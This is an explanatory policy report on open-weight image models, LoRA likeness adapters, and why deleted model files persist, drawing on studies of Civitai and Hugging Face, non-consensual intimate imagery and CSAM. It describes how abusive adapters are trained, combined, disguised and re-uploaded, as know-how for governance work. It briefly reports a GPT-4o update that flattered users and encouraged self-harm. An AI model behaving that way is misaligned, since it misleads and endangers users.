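# Fine-tuned open-weight image models: why their files persist, how they circulate, and how they can be governed

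## Open weights, fine-tuning and adapter files

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let customers send prompts over the internet. Others publish the model as a file. Anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run it on their own machine, change it and share the changed version. Many people have done this since Stable Diffusion was released in 2022. They train the published model a little further on pictures they choose, until it reliably produces a certain art style, product or face, and then post the result on hosting sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a count of more than 100,000 Stable Diffusion variants on Civitai alone.

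Most of these files are made for ordinary creative purposes, but some are made to produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. If such a file is deleted from one site, every downloaded copy still works. The usual methods of dealing with harmful pictures online are also poorly suited to these files because of how the files work.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

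Most open-weight image models work by diffusion, which in practice means removing noise. During training, software takes a captioned picture, mixes in a known amount of random noise, and runs a neural network that outputs an estimate of the noise. It compares the estimate with the truth and nudges the network's internal numbers so that the error shrinks, then moves on to the next picture, through hundreds of millions of them. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion. In slightly simplified notation, their training minimises

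L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise added to the picture, z_t is the noisy picture at noise level t, c is the caption in numerical form, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. E is the average over many pictures and draws of noise. The subscript θ matters most for governance because it stands for the weights, the model's learned numbers, which determine what it produces. FLUX.1, a widely used model from the German company Black Forest Labs, has about 12 billion weights. A weights file contains only numbers for the network to multiply and add, not stored pictures or written rules.

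To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing a little of the estimated noise each time. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, used 50 steps for test pictures with one version of FLUX.1; another version, trained for speed, can make a picture in one. The prompt guides every step. A text encoder converts the words into lists of numbers, and a mechanism called cross-attention mixes information from the most relevant words into each part of the unfinished picture.

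Rombach and colleagues noted that training the best models of the time that ran diffusion directly on pixels often took hundreds of days of graphics-processor time. They reduced this time by compressing each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, running the diffusion on that grid, and decoding the result. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the compression reduces a picture 512 pixels square from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, which is a large part of why the model can run on a home computer.

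Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, describe image generation as x = M(p, z), where the model M takes a prompt p and starting noise z and returns a picture x. Changing either input changes the picture. Generating a picture takes seconds on a graphics processor and minutes on an ordinary processor.

Newer models depart from parts of this design. FLUX.1 replaces the older network with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and estimates a straight path from noise to picture instead of the noise. Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image, whose weights the company released in November 2026, composes the picture without diffusion. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), it generates visual tokens one after another, much as a language model generates text, and a decoder turns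 them into an image. The governance problem is the same for these models because it comes from the release of the weights.

### Open and closed access

Hawkins and colleagues classify an image model as open if users can download its weights, then run and modify it without the developer's oversight. The developer of a closed model processes every request, and so can refuse a prompt, inspect an image before sending it, or close an account. Developers lack these controls when users run downloaded weights themselves.

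A developer can release some versions of a model as open weights and keep others closed. Greenberg describes three versions of FLUX.1 that share one 12-billion-parameter architecture. Customers can use the strongest, *pro*, only through paid services, while anyone can download *dev* and *schnell*. VentureBeat reported that Black Forest Labs split the next generation in a similar way, offering FLUX.2 Pro and Flex only as hosted services and Dev as a download. The company now also lists FLUX 3 Image Klein, with 5.6 billion parameters, among its downloadable models.

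"Open-weight" is a narrower claim than "open source". The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records that FLUX.2 Dev has a non-commercial licence and a gated download, and that the index found no list of the training data. Such a licence gives the developer a legal claim against someone who breaks it, but no technical control over the file. Open weights also don't guarantee that a model can run on a home computer. The reference set-up for Nvidia's model uses four data-centre graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. The Decoder reported that the smaller FLUX.2 Klein runs on consumer cards, and that the download includes filters for sexual and other unsafe content in prompts and pictures. On a private machine, the owner decides whether to run those filters.

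Some closed models can also be fine-tuned. Creţu and colleagues point out that OpenAI has offered fine-tuning of its closed GPT-4o model as a service. The customised model stays on OpenAI's servers, where the company can watch its use and switch it off.

### What fine-tuning produces

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller set of images. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of someone who wants better pictures of livestock and trains on photographs of cows. Fine-tuning uses the training procedure described above, but with less data, and the method determines which numbers change.

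The most direct method updates all the weights and saves a full checkpoint, a complete new model as large as the one it started from. Pony and Illustrious, two popular community models, are full fine-tunes of SDXL, a later member of the Stable Diffusion family. People also make new checkpoints without training, by blending the weights of two existing models into a merged model. Civitai users can do this on the site itself, according to *Policy or Community* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026). A merged model keeps something from each parent model, and nobody can tell from its name what went into the parents.

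Textual inversion leaves the model unchanged. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, took three to five pictures of an object or style and searched for a single new "word" that would make the model reproduce it. This "word" is a list of numbers in the space where the text encoder represents ordinary words, and the user gives it a placeholder name for use in prompts. The resulting file is tiny, but it can only produce what the base model can already draw.

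In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the weights themselves on a similarly small set of pictures and tied the subject, such as a particular dog, to a rare word, so that a prompt containing the word produces that dog. They also trained the model on pictures of dogs it had generated before fine-tuning, which keeps other dogs it generates from coming to resemble the one in the photographs.

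DreamBooth preserved a subject's likeness much better than textual inversion did. Ruiz and colleagues collected 1,800 answers from 72 people comparing the two methods on Stable Diffusion. The raters judged DreamBooth better at preserving the subject's identity in 68% of comparisons, against 22% for textual inversion. DreamBooth's inventors ran this test themselves, on objects and pets, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the choice of examples. The drawback was file size, because the original DreamBooth changed every layer and so produced another full checkpoint for each new subject.

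Adapters removed that drawback. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that takes effect only when a user loads it with a compatible base model. Nearly all adapters use a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, and people often call the files "LoRAs". A likeness adapter combines this technique with the DreamBooth idea of using a rare word and a handful of pictures, and is trained to reproduce the appearance of one identifiable person.

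Image models can now depict a particular subject without fine-tuning. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), a survey of the field, describes FastComposer, a method that uses images of the subjects instead of fine-tuning. General models now accept pictures as input too. MiniMax's H3-Image, whose weights were released in November 2026, can generate and edit pictures, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026). Even a fully effective rule on likeness adapters would therefore leave other ways to make the same picture.

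### The arithmetic of an adapter

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed low-rank adaptation for language models, where storing a full copy of a huge model for every task had become impractical. A neural network consists largely of matrices, rectangular tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning replaces a matrix W with a new one of the same size. LoRA freezes W and learns only a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

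W' = W + BA

FLUX.1 represents each small patch of a picture, and each piece of the prompt, as a list of 3,072 numbers, so a matrix that maps one such list to another is 3,072 by 3,072 and holds 9,437,184 weights. In a correction of rank 16, A has 16 rows and 3,072 columns and reduces the incoming list to 16 numbers; B has 3,072 rows and 16 columns and expands those 16 back to full length. Each contains 49,152 numbers, which makes 98,304 for the pair, or 96 times fewer than the full matrix. In general, a rank-r correction to a square matrix of width d needs d/(2r) times fewer numbers than the full matrix, so doubling the rank halves that ratio.

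These settings are typical. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting platform as part of work on identifying an adapter's content from its weights. Rank 16 was the most common, found in 47% of the adapters with a readable rank, and 69% of the adapters with a known base model were built on FLUX models.

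Hu and colleagues hypothesized that such a small correction can be enough because a trained model already has the general abilities, so adapting it to a narrow task takes only a simple change. On GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice. Image adapters rely on the same assumption. The base model can already depict faces, light and fabric, and the adapter adds what is specific to one subject.

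Training an adapter takes less memory because the software has to keep extra data only for the weights it is changing. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The saving in storage is much larger. At two bytes per number, the whole of FLUX.1 takes about 24 GB, while an adapter that corrected a hundred matrices of the size above would take about 20 MB. Africa and colleagues put the usual adapter size at only a few megabytes. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted copies of GPT-3 would take up 35 TB as full models, but 354 GB as one base model and a hundred adapters.

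Adapters combine easily because each correction is added to the original weights W. A user can strengthen or weaken an adapter by multiplying BA by a constant, or load two at once, perhaps one for a character and another for a drawing style, to get W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. The sum can always be computed, but the picture may not look good. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats mixing several adapters as a research area of its own. A user can also add BA into W permanently and save the result as an ordinary checkpoint, which has no separate adapter file to find.

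An adapter needs a compatible base model. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong*, used ComfyUI, a popular program for assembling image-generation steps, to load an adapter made for SDXL into the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The file loaded without an error because 486 of its 2,364 blocks of numbers happened to match layers with the same names, but the intended style was lost. Pony, a fine-tune of SDXL, has the same internal dimensions as SDXL and is compatible with SDXL adapters. One adapter can therefore work with a whole family of models fine-tuned from the same base, and withdrawing the original base would not disable it.

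### Who can train one, and what for

Hawkins and colleagues, who counted likeness models on hosting sites, report that making one can take as few as 20 images, 24 GB of graphics memory and around 15 minutes. They took these figures from model descriptions and online tutorials and trained nothing themselves, so the figures are best read as the favourable end of a range. Some of the most popular models were described as using around 200 images. Creţu and colleagues similarly report that fine-tuning and personalisation typically take less than an hour on a small graphics processor, that such processors are cheap to rent, and that some web services will personalise a model in one click. A hobbyist with no research background or institutional support can therefore make a model file, so there are far too many potential makers for anyone to supervise individually.

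Most of those makers have ordinary aims. Kang and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who build and share image models in their own time. They included a hair designer whose model renders Afro hair textures, a physiotherapist making teaching materials, an engineer interested in 1980s fashion, and several people devoted to anime characters. This small group of volunteers cannot show how common each interest is in the whole community, but it gives a sense of the range. Ruiz and colleagues tested DreamBooth on backpacks, sunglasses, cats and dogs, and used it to depict a pet in the style of famous artists. Commercially, Black Forest Labs offers retailers a version of its model fine-tuned on their own catalogue to make product pictures.

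People also train adapters on their own faces, for portraits or avatars. Training one on a stranger's face uses the same software and produces the same kind of file. The weights in that file don't show whether the person agreed.

### Prohibited images and the files that make them

Two categories of harmful output recur in law and in platform rules. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude imagery of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. The term excludes sexual images of invented adults and images that their subject agreed to. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is visual material that depicts the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, regardless of consent. Africa and colleagues use a definition that expressly includes AI-generated images as well as photographs, videos and livestreams. Creţu and colleagues note that laws around the world already criminalise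 photographic AI-generated material that reproduces the likeness of a real child, while the legal status of drawings and other fictional depictions varies by country.

Both definitions describe images, whereas a model file is used to generate them. In the notation x = M(p, z), an image is a single, fixed x. Someone can look at it, judge it against a legal definition and search for copies of it. The file supplies M, or for an adapter, a change to M, and each new prompt p or noise sample z produces a new image. Hawkins and colleagues call the number of images from one such model "potentially limitless".

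The file itself contains no viewable images. Ruiz and colleagues observed that badly done fine-tuning can yield near-copies of the training photographs, but the generated images are normally new, and the training set may have been harmless. Someone can use an adapter trained only on ordinary portraits of a woman to produce NCII by loading it with a base model that generates sexual imagery. Download figures don't measure the harm either, since one copy may go unused while another produces thousands of images. Hawkins and colleagues could count the models and downloads but not the images, because people generate them on private machines.

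## Why a released model file cannot be recalled

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The reversal reached every user because they all used the model through OpenAI's servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released for download. A developer can make such a model harder to get by no longer distributing it, but has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

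People usually argue that a released image model cannot be recalled because copies are perfect and almost free, they run offline without the developer, and a single surviving copy restores the full capability. They add that removing pictures leaves the model that made them intact, and that if every copy of an adapter disappeared, someone could train it again from photographs. Some of these premises are strictly true, but others hold only to a degree, so deleting copies can do more good than the argument suggests.

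### The premises

A copy of a model file has exactly the same weights as the original. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the two files' cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents that change if a single bit changes. Download time depends on the file's size. On a 100-megabit connection, a 20 MB adapter takes under two seconds and the 24 GB of FLUX.1 takes about half an hour. Hosting copies for other people takes storage and bandwidth, but free hosting sites provide most of both. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites for image models advertised for uses that the sites' own policies prohibit or restrict, a broad category that includes legal pornography and copyrighted characters. They found two Hugging Face repositories that, judging by the file names, appeared to hold the same 9,982 files.

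The premise that a model can be run offline also holds strictly for anyone with a suitable computer, and Casper and colleagues describe the filters that developers supply with the weights as trivial to disable. But many people don't have such a computer or would rather not set one up, and commercial services can run models for them. Wang and colleagues matched 3,930 entries on two of these services to the models they had collected. A company that runs a model for its customers can refuse a request or drop the model altogether, so the premise holds for the file but not for everyone who uses the model.

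A single surviving copy contains the complete weights, and its owner could upload them to every hosting site again. Until then, only the owner can use it. To use an adapter, other people need to know which base model it fits and, often, which words its maker tied to the subject. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 77% of the models came with such words. Of the 942 Hugging Face repositories they traced as storage for one archive, 80% had no description or an empty one. An unlabelled file can still generate the face it was trained on, but a stranger has little reason to download it.

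Anyone who has the model file can replace a deleted picture the same evening, and deleting the file leaves every picture already made with it in place. A person depicted without consent therefore needs both the file and the pictures removed.

The retraining premise varies most from case to case. Hawkins and colleagues' figures of about 20 images and 15 minutes suggest that a determined person could easily replace a deleted likeness adapter, which is roughly right if they have the equipment, the skill and a well-photographed target. It is less true of a file trained on child sexual abuse images, because replacing it would mean obtaining such images again, and possessing them is a serious crime. The premise fails for base models. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* puts the training of the first Stable Diffusion models at 150,000 hours of data-centre processor time. Hardly anyone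 who lost their copy of a base model could make a new one, so its survival depends on copying alone.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) strengthen the retraining objection in *From Celebrities to Anyone*. They collected posts from a 4chan message board over 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people, 56% of which depicted people who were not public figures. They note that some current methods need one photograph of the target and no adapter. Deleting every likeness adapter would therefore not protect people who are not public figures from these methods.

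Ready-made adapters still seem to matter for famous targets, though. SDXL, the most common base among the fine-tuned models shared on the board, accounted for 36% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but 18% of those of other people. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to the many SDXL adapters of particular celebrities. Automated classifiers supplied these labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a twofold gap suggests that not everyone finds it easy to train their own. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 75% of requests for resources on 4chan were for tools to generate images independently, so many requesters were looking for something that somebody else had already made.

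### How likely a copy is to return

Suppose that n people have downloaded a file before its deletion, and that each of them later re-uploads it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Hawkins and colleagues' counts for Civitai imply an average of about 433 downloads per likeness model. Nobody has measured how likely a downloader is to re-upload a deleted file. If one in 200 would, the chance that a model with 433 downloads never returns is about 11%. If one in 10,000 would, the chance is about 96%. Without that measurement, we can't say with confidence that deleted files always come back or that they rarely do.

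Downloads are also distributed very unevenly, so putting the average into the formula underestimates how many files disappear. The hundred most popular likeness models had about 14,300 downloads each, and a file with that many would return roughly three times in four even at the lower probability. Most models have far fewer. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of all models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 0.01% account for 49.6% of the total. As an example, take two files with 20 and 846 downloads, which also average 433. At p = 0.5%, their chances of disappearing are about 90% and 1%, so the expected share lost is 46%, not the 11% calculated from the average.

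Repeat downloads also raise the 11% figure. If everyone in the count had downloaded the file twice, n would halve and the figure would be 34%.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption of independence, which here overstates the chance that a file persists. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to only 424 accounts. When a small group copies in bulk, a file's survival depends much more on whether the group copied it before deletion than on how many other people downloaded it. If such a group has an even chance of having copied a file, the 96% falls to 48%.

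404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 models banned from Civitai had reappeared on Hugging Face, when Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. That is about a tenth, which is a minimum because it covers only what one reporter could find on one site. As a rough check on p, a tenth would correspond to about 0.024%, assuming 433 downloads per file and independent downloaders.

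Two studies report higher figures, but both counted only files that had survived. Wang and colleagues found that 12% of the models they collected from one archive were no longer available on the site that first hosted them. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the models shared on 4chan through an archive had been deleted at source at least once. These findings show that deletion often fails, but the percentages exclude files that vanished completely.

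### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its withdrawal

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the best test of whether a base model outlives its publisher. The company Runway created it with funding from Stability AI and published it on Hugging Face in 2022. Stability AI made an early takedown request, which is the subject of the Hugging Face discussion *Report : Legal issue(s)*, but later dropped it.

IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that the model disappeared from Runway's Hugging Face page at the end of August 2024. The magazine had asked Hugging Face and Civitai why they hosted a model trained on LAION-5B, a dataset in which Stanford researchers had found hundreds of items of CSAM. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model, and Runway did not reply to questions, so the reason remains unknown. The model had been the most popular image generator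 on Hugging Face over the previous month, with more than 6 million downloads. Civitai still offered it, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

Replacements appeared almost at once, and one archival copy on Hugging Face is dated 29 August 2024. Hawkins and colleagues, writing some months after the withdrawal, still found more than 3 million downloads a month for the 1.5 base model. Hugging Face showed 2.36 million for the main community copy in November 2025. By March 2026 the figure was 1.51 million, with another 163,000 for a separate archival copy, according to Hugging Face's *Image Generation*, a list of models with their download counts. On the same list, SDXL had 1.78 million and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a much newer official release, had 86,500, about one-seventeenth of the withdrawn model's figure. DeepInfra's *stable diffusion v1 5* page also still offered the model through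 commercial hosting in September 2025.

The base model remained available long after its publisher's page was gone. The download counts don't show how many people used it, because software fetches models automatically and one busy program can add thousands of downloads. The fall from 6 million to 1.5 million may be due partly to the withdrawal and partly to people moving to newer models, but the counts don't show how much each contributed.

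This was also an easy test of persistence. The model's licence allowed redistribution, so the people who re-posted it had no need to hide. Runway stopped hosting its own copy, but there is no sign that it tried to recall the model by asking others to stop hosting theirs. A file that is illegal to host would be harder to keep online, at least on sites that comply with the law.

Derived models make a recall harder still. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories to see whether restrictions on use persisted as people built one model from another. Visible evidence of a restriction had a half-life of 1.31 steps, which leaves about a fifth after three. The capabilities often carry over in the weights. The largest families in the audit are language models, and image models may behave somewhat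 differently. But if restrictions stated on a live page disappear this quickly, a withdrawal made only by removing the page is unlikely to reach the models derived from the original.

### Images, pirated films and malicious software

People have long tried to remove things from the internet, and the obvious comparisons with those efforts are each useful up to a point.

Intimate images are the closest comparison. They can also be copied perfectly, and a site can block exact copies of a known image by matching their hashes. But blocking a model file limits the supply of images that don't exist yet, rather than the harm from an existing one. Private copies also differ, because an intimate image continues the violation whenever someone looks at it, while an unused model file does nothing until someone runs it.

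Model files, like pirated films, cost little to copy, and even the makers of prohibited models have trouble with unauthorised copies. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models to protect them from theft. The developers can search for the phrases to find re-uploads, and strictly moderated sites may remove copies that contain them. A film studio can also win customers back by offering a legal version that is cheap and convenient to watch. Victims of NCII have no such substitute to offer, because no acceptable product meets the demand for sexual images of a particular person who has refused them. And even if every copy of a model of that person disappeared, someone could remake it from twenty photographs, which is not possible with a film.

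Malicious software also runs without its author and survives in private collections. But it has to work on somebody else's computer, so defenders can make every existing copy useless by repairing the flaw it exploits. A model file runs on its user's own machine, so the person it depicts has no flaw to repair that would stop it from working.

### What deletion still achieves

It is much easier to make a model file hard to get than to erase every copy. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported on LAION-5B in 2023. According to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*, one of the recommendations was that reputable sites drop an older Stable Diffusion release, so that it survived only in "the darkest corners of the internet". Such a removal can be worthwhile even if some copies remain.

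Removing a released model file can still limit its use, because obstacles deter casual users far more than committed ones, and most people are not committed. Removal takes a file out of search results, and the re-uploads that 404 Media found had generic names, so searching Hugging Face for the person depicted would not turn them up. People who knew of a separate index could still find them, so an outside site can restore much of the lost access. Smaller obstacles also put people off. In the forum thread *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a user who missed that model got links to copies, and the next question was whether an online version existed, since the copies seemed to be for installing on a computer. But when aki0327 reported that Runway's page for version 1.5 returned an error, someone replied with a working alternative.

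Removal can also cut income, because a listing on a hosting site also serves as an advertisement. Wang and colleagues found a network of 668 models whose descriptions pointed to a commission service with 914 completed orders. The effect may be modest, however. Hawkins and colleagues counted roughly $1,500 in tips for all the likeness models on Civitai, which suggests that direct payment on the site was never the main attraction. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also note in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) that earlier research on payment restrictions found that sites and creators tend to switch to other sources of money.

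Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's own results are the strongest evidence against the reply. In late April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them on notice. A week later MrDeepfakes, then one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other sites. For each one, they forecast posting in its deepfake or AI section from a mix of its other pornographic sections, weighted to match the earlier trend. Activity rose above the forecast on all three. One site had 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors, and a 4chan board where most opening posts asked for such images had about 3,300 more posts a week.

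This should lower confidence that closing one large site reduces the total. It is weaker evidence about deleting model files, because the researchers counted posts, not available models. They also saw no sign that the three sites were removing anything, so users had somewhere convenient to go. On one site the increase began before the vote. The forecast was based on sections with little AI content, so it could not account for improvements in AI tools over the same months, which might have raised posting anyway. The displacement looks briefer in *It Takes a Forum*, where mentions of shared tools on 4chan spiked in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai removed its models of real people, and then subsided.

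Old adapters also fall out of use, though slowly, as people move to new base models. An adapter made for SDXL doesn't work on FLUX, and *Dream machine* (2026), a survey of creative AI tools, reports that FLUX had largely replaced SDXL as the default open-weight model by the end of 2025. But an old adapter keeps working for anyone who keeps its base model, and the people making prohibited images have been slow to upgrade. Of the fine-tuned models that Cui and colleagues found shared on 4chan in early 2026, 36% were built on SDXL and 30% on FLUX. SDXL also runs on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, so it is cheap to keep using.

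The tools and data used with a model file stay useful longer than the file itself. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online community that runs language models at home, found that members particularly valued tools that work across many models because individual releases go out of date so quickly. For image makers, training software and collections of photographs are similarly reusable. *It Takes a Forum* found that the file-sharing links posted on 4chan by leading contributors typically led to finished models or sets of pictures of the target. A set of pictures can be used to train an adapter for whichever base model comes next.

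## How adapters circulate between hosting sites

Civitai hosted most public adapters of real people until it banned them in May 2025. Each adapter's page included the file, the person's name, sample pictures, the base model it needed and a download count. After the ban, many of the copies that people re-posted elsewhere lacked the name and the pictures.

Civitai combined several jobs that other people and sites can do separately. An uploader posts a file, and may have trained it or copied it from somewhere else. A host stores the file and sends it to anyone who asks for it. An index connects a description, such as a person's name, to the file's address. The index can be a site's own search page or a separate website that holds no model files. The downloader runs the file. Civitai also had requesters, who described an adapter or picture they wanted and offered a reward to whoever made it.

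People usually generate the sexual images after downloading adapters, where the host can't see it happen. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, explained that Civitai had always banned non-consensual sexual images but allowed adapters of real people and, separately, adapters for particular sexual acts. People downloaded one of each, combined them on their own or rented machines, and posted the results on pornography sites, Telegram and social media. Even if Civitai had enforced its rule on every image on its site, it would still have supplied both adapters.

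### Counting adapters of real people

Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, with 14,908,183 downloads in total, and 80% were also tagged "LoRA".

These models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had posted 975. About half of the accounts (1,397) had posted one model each, together supplying only 4% of the models, while the rest averaged more than 23 each. Because so few people make so many of the models, Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning uploaders who break the rules. Bans could slow the supply of new models, at least until the same people opened new accounts, but they would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

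Tags record only what an uploader chose to write. Of the celebrity models, 0.2% were tagged "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work), while 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid the more explicit tags, and the low figures don't show that few people used the models to make such images. 20% of the models were tagged "female" and 0.3% "male". Most had neither tag, so the tags don't show what share of the models depict women.

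To estimate that share, Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that had "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, leaving out the least used. They judged 2,083 to be likeness models, and 96% of those depicted women. The 96% describes only this smaller set, but the share is probably similar among the 34,439, because 97 of the hundred most popular models in that set depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

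A model's name often identifies the person it depicts, but it doesn't show whether she agreed or what downloaders do with the file. People depicted by models tagged "Celebrity" aren't necessarily famous. More than a thousand of these models also had a tag referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The first celebrity model appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai launched. In December 2024 alone, uploaders added almost 2,400. Monthly uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, and Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to the new model's quality and the low cost of fine-tuning it. In their smaller dataset, likeness models rose to 44% of FLUX adapters by December, which supports this explanation. But the dataset includes only Civitai adapters with at least 250 downloads and a recognisable model family in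 the name, so the share among all FLUX adapters on the site may be different.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, gathered records of 231,252 models and 40.6 million images from Civitai over roughly the same two years. They used a different marker, a "person of interest" flag in the site's records, and found it on 33,804 adapters, or 15% of all adapters. The two counts are close but not independent, since both rely on labels from the same site. Both would also miss an unlabelled adapter of a private person.

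Many of the flagged adapters had disguised spellings of people's names. Wagner and Cetinic restored the ordinary spellings, extracted the names with software and used a language model to guess each person's profession and country. This produced a list of 16,078 people, with at most about two adapters each on average. Someone trying to remove adapters of herself might have to find more than one. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. The language model will have misclassified some people, particularly obscure ones.

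Wagner and Cetinic also report that the share of images on Civitai rated NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They counted every rating above the mildest as NSFW, including one that covers revealing clothing and light violence, so the share of explicit images was lower. The figures also cover only images that people chose to post on Civitai, which had to follow the site's rules on real people.

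### Paid requests

Civitai introduced paid requests called bounties in late 2023. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one early request for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online. The requester offered Buzz, a site currency that cost a dollar per thousand, and other users competed to earn it.

Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 public requests from October 2023 to January 2025 for *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*. About 62% asked for an adapter and 30% for finished pictures, so most requesters were offering to pay for a reusable tool. The rewards averaged between five and six dollars and totaled about $27,000, although comments on some requests mentioned further payments outside the system.

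Recognition may have mattered more to the makers than money. Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai ran a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. An earlier study of 87,000 models on the site, published by Wei and colleagues in 2024, found that creators of abusive content often became prominent there.

Of the 4,847 requests, 323 were for depictions of real people, and 289 of those targeted women. Ghosh and colleagues classed only 24 of the 323 as NSFW, but that label depends on the requester's example pictures and wording. Someone could request an adapter with ordinary portraits, then combine it with a sexual adapter on their own computer. The method probably also missed some explicit requests. The language model that sorted them refused to process the most explicit pictures, so the researchers gave it only the title and description of requests rated NSFW, and it would have missed any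 that identified their target only in a picture. One person checked the results, to limit exposure to disturbing material. The data also exclude requests that Civitai deleted before the researchers collected them.

The busiest fifth of requesters posted 56% of the requests for real people, compared with 49% of NSFW requests. Ghosh and colleagues measure this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone posts equally and approaches 1 when one person posts almost everything. It was 0.45 for requests for real people. Hawkins and colleagues' figures imply a higher value for uploads. Half of the uploading accounts supplied 4% of the models, which gives a coefficient of at least 0.46 even if the other accounts all posted the same number. One of those posted 975, which suggests the coefficient is higher still. Acting against the busiest accounts would therefore probably reduce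 uploads more than requests.

Civitai applied its controls on requests unevenly. Some requests for real people carried a notice that allowed only work-safe images and non-commercial use, and gave the person depicted a way to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the requests classed as safe for work, but on only 14 of the 24 (58%) classed as NSFW. In August 2024 Civitai banned requests for real people, but they continued. The ban did not remove existing adapters of real people or keep new ones off the site, and uploads of celebrity models jumped that month, when FLUX.1 came out.

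Four requesters claimed that the pictures showed themselves or their spouse. One did so only after other users questioned the ethics of the request. Civitai had no procedure for the person depicted to confirm such a claim.

### The 2025 ban and the re-uploads

Under pressure from payment processors in spring 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people from earning money from content that depicted real people, and made such content harder to find, 404 Media reported. These changes didn't satisfy its card processor. In May, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had lost its card processing and would stop taking card payments on 23 May, which would prevent users from buying Buzz or starting memberships.

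On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images depicting real people, including non-sexual ones. The company said that talks with "specialist payment partners" depended on the change and that it had to finish the removals within the week. According to Maiberg, it also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had just become US law, and the European Union's AI Act.

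Maiberg had been reporting on Civitai's role in non-consensual pornography since 2023, but the site kept hosting adapters of real people. Losing card payments led it to ban them within days. Payment processors have less influence over the copies on Hugging Face, because downloading a free file there involves no purchase for them to block. Their pressure also produced a very broad rule, which covered public figures whom people might well want to mock. Two of the banned models that 404 Media later found on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin.

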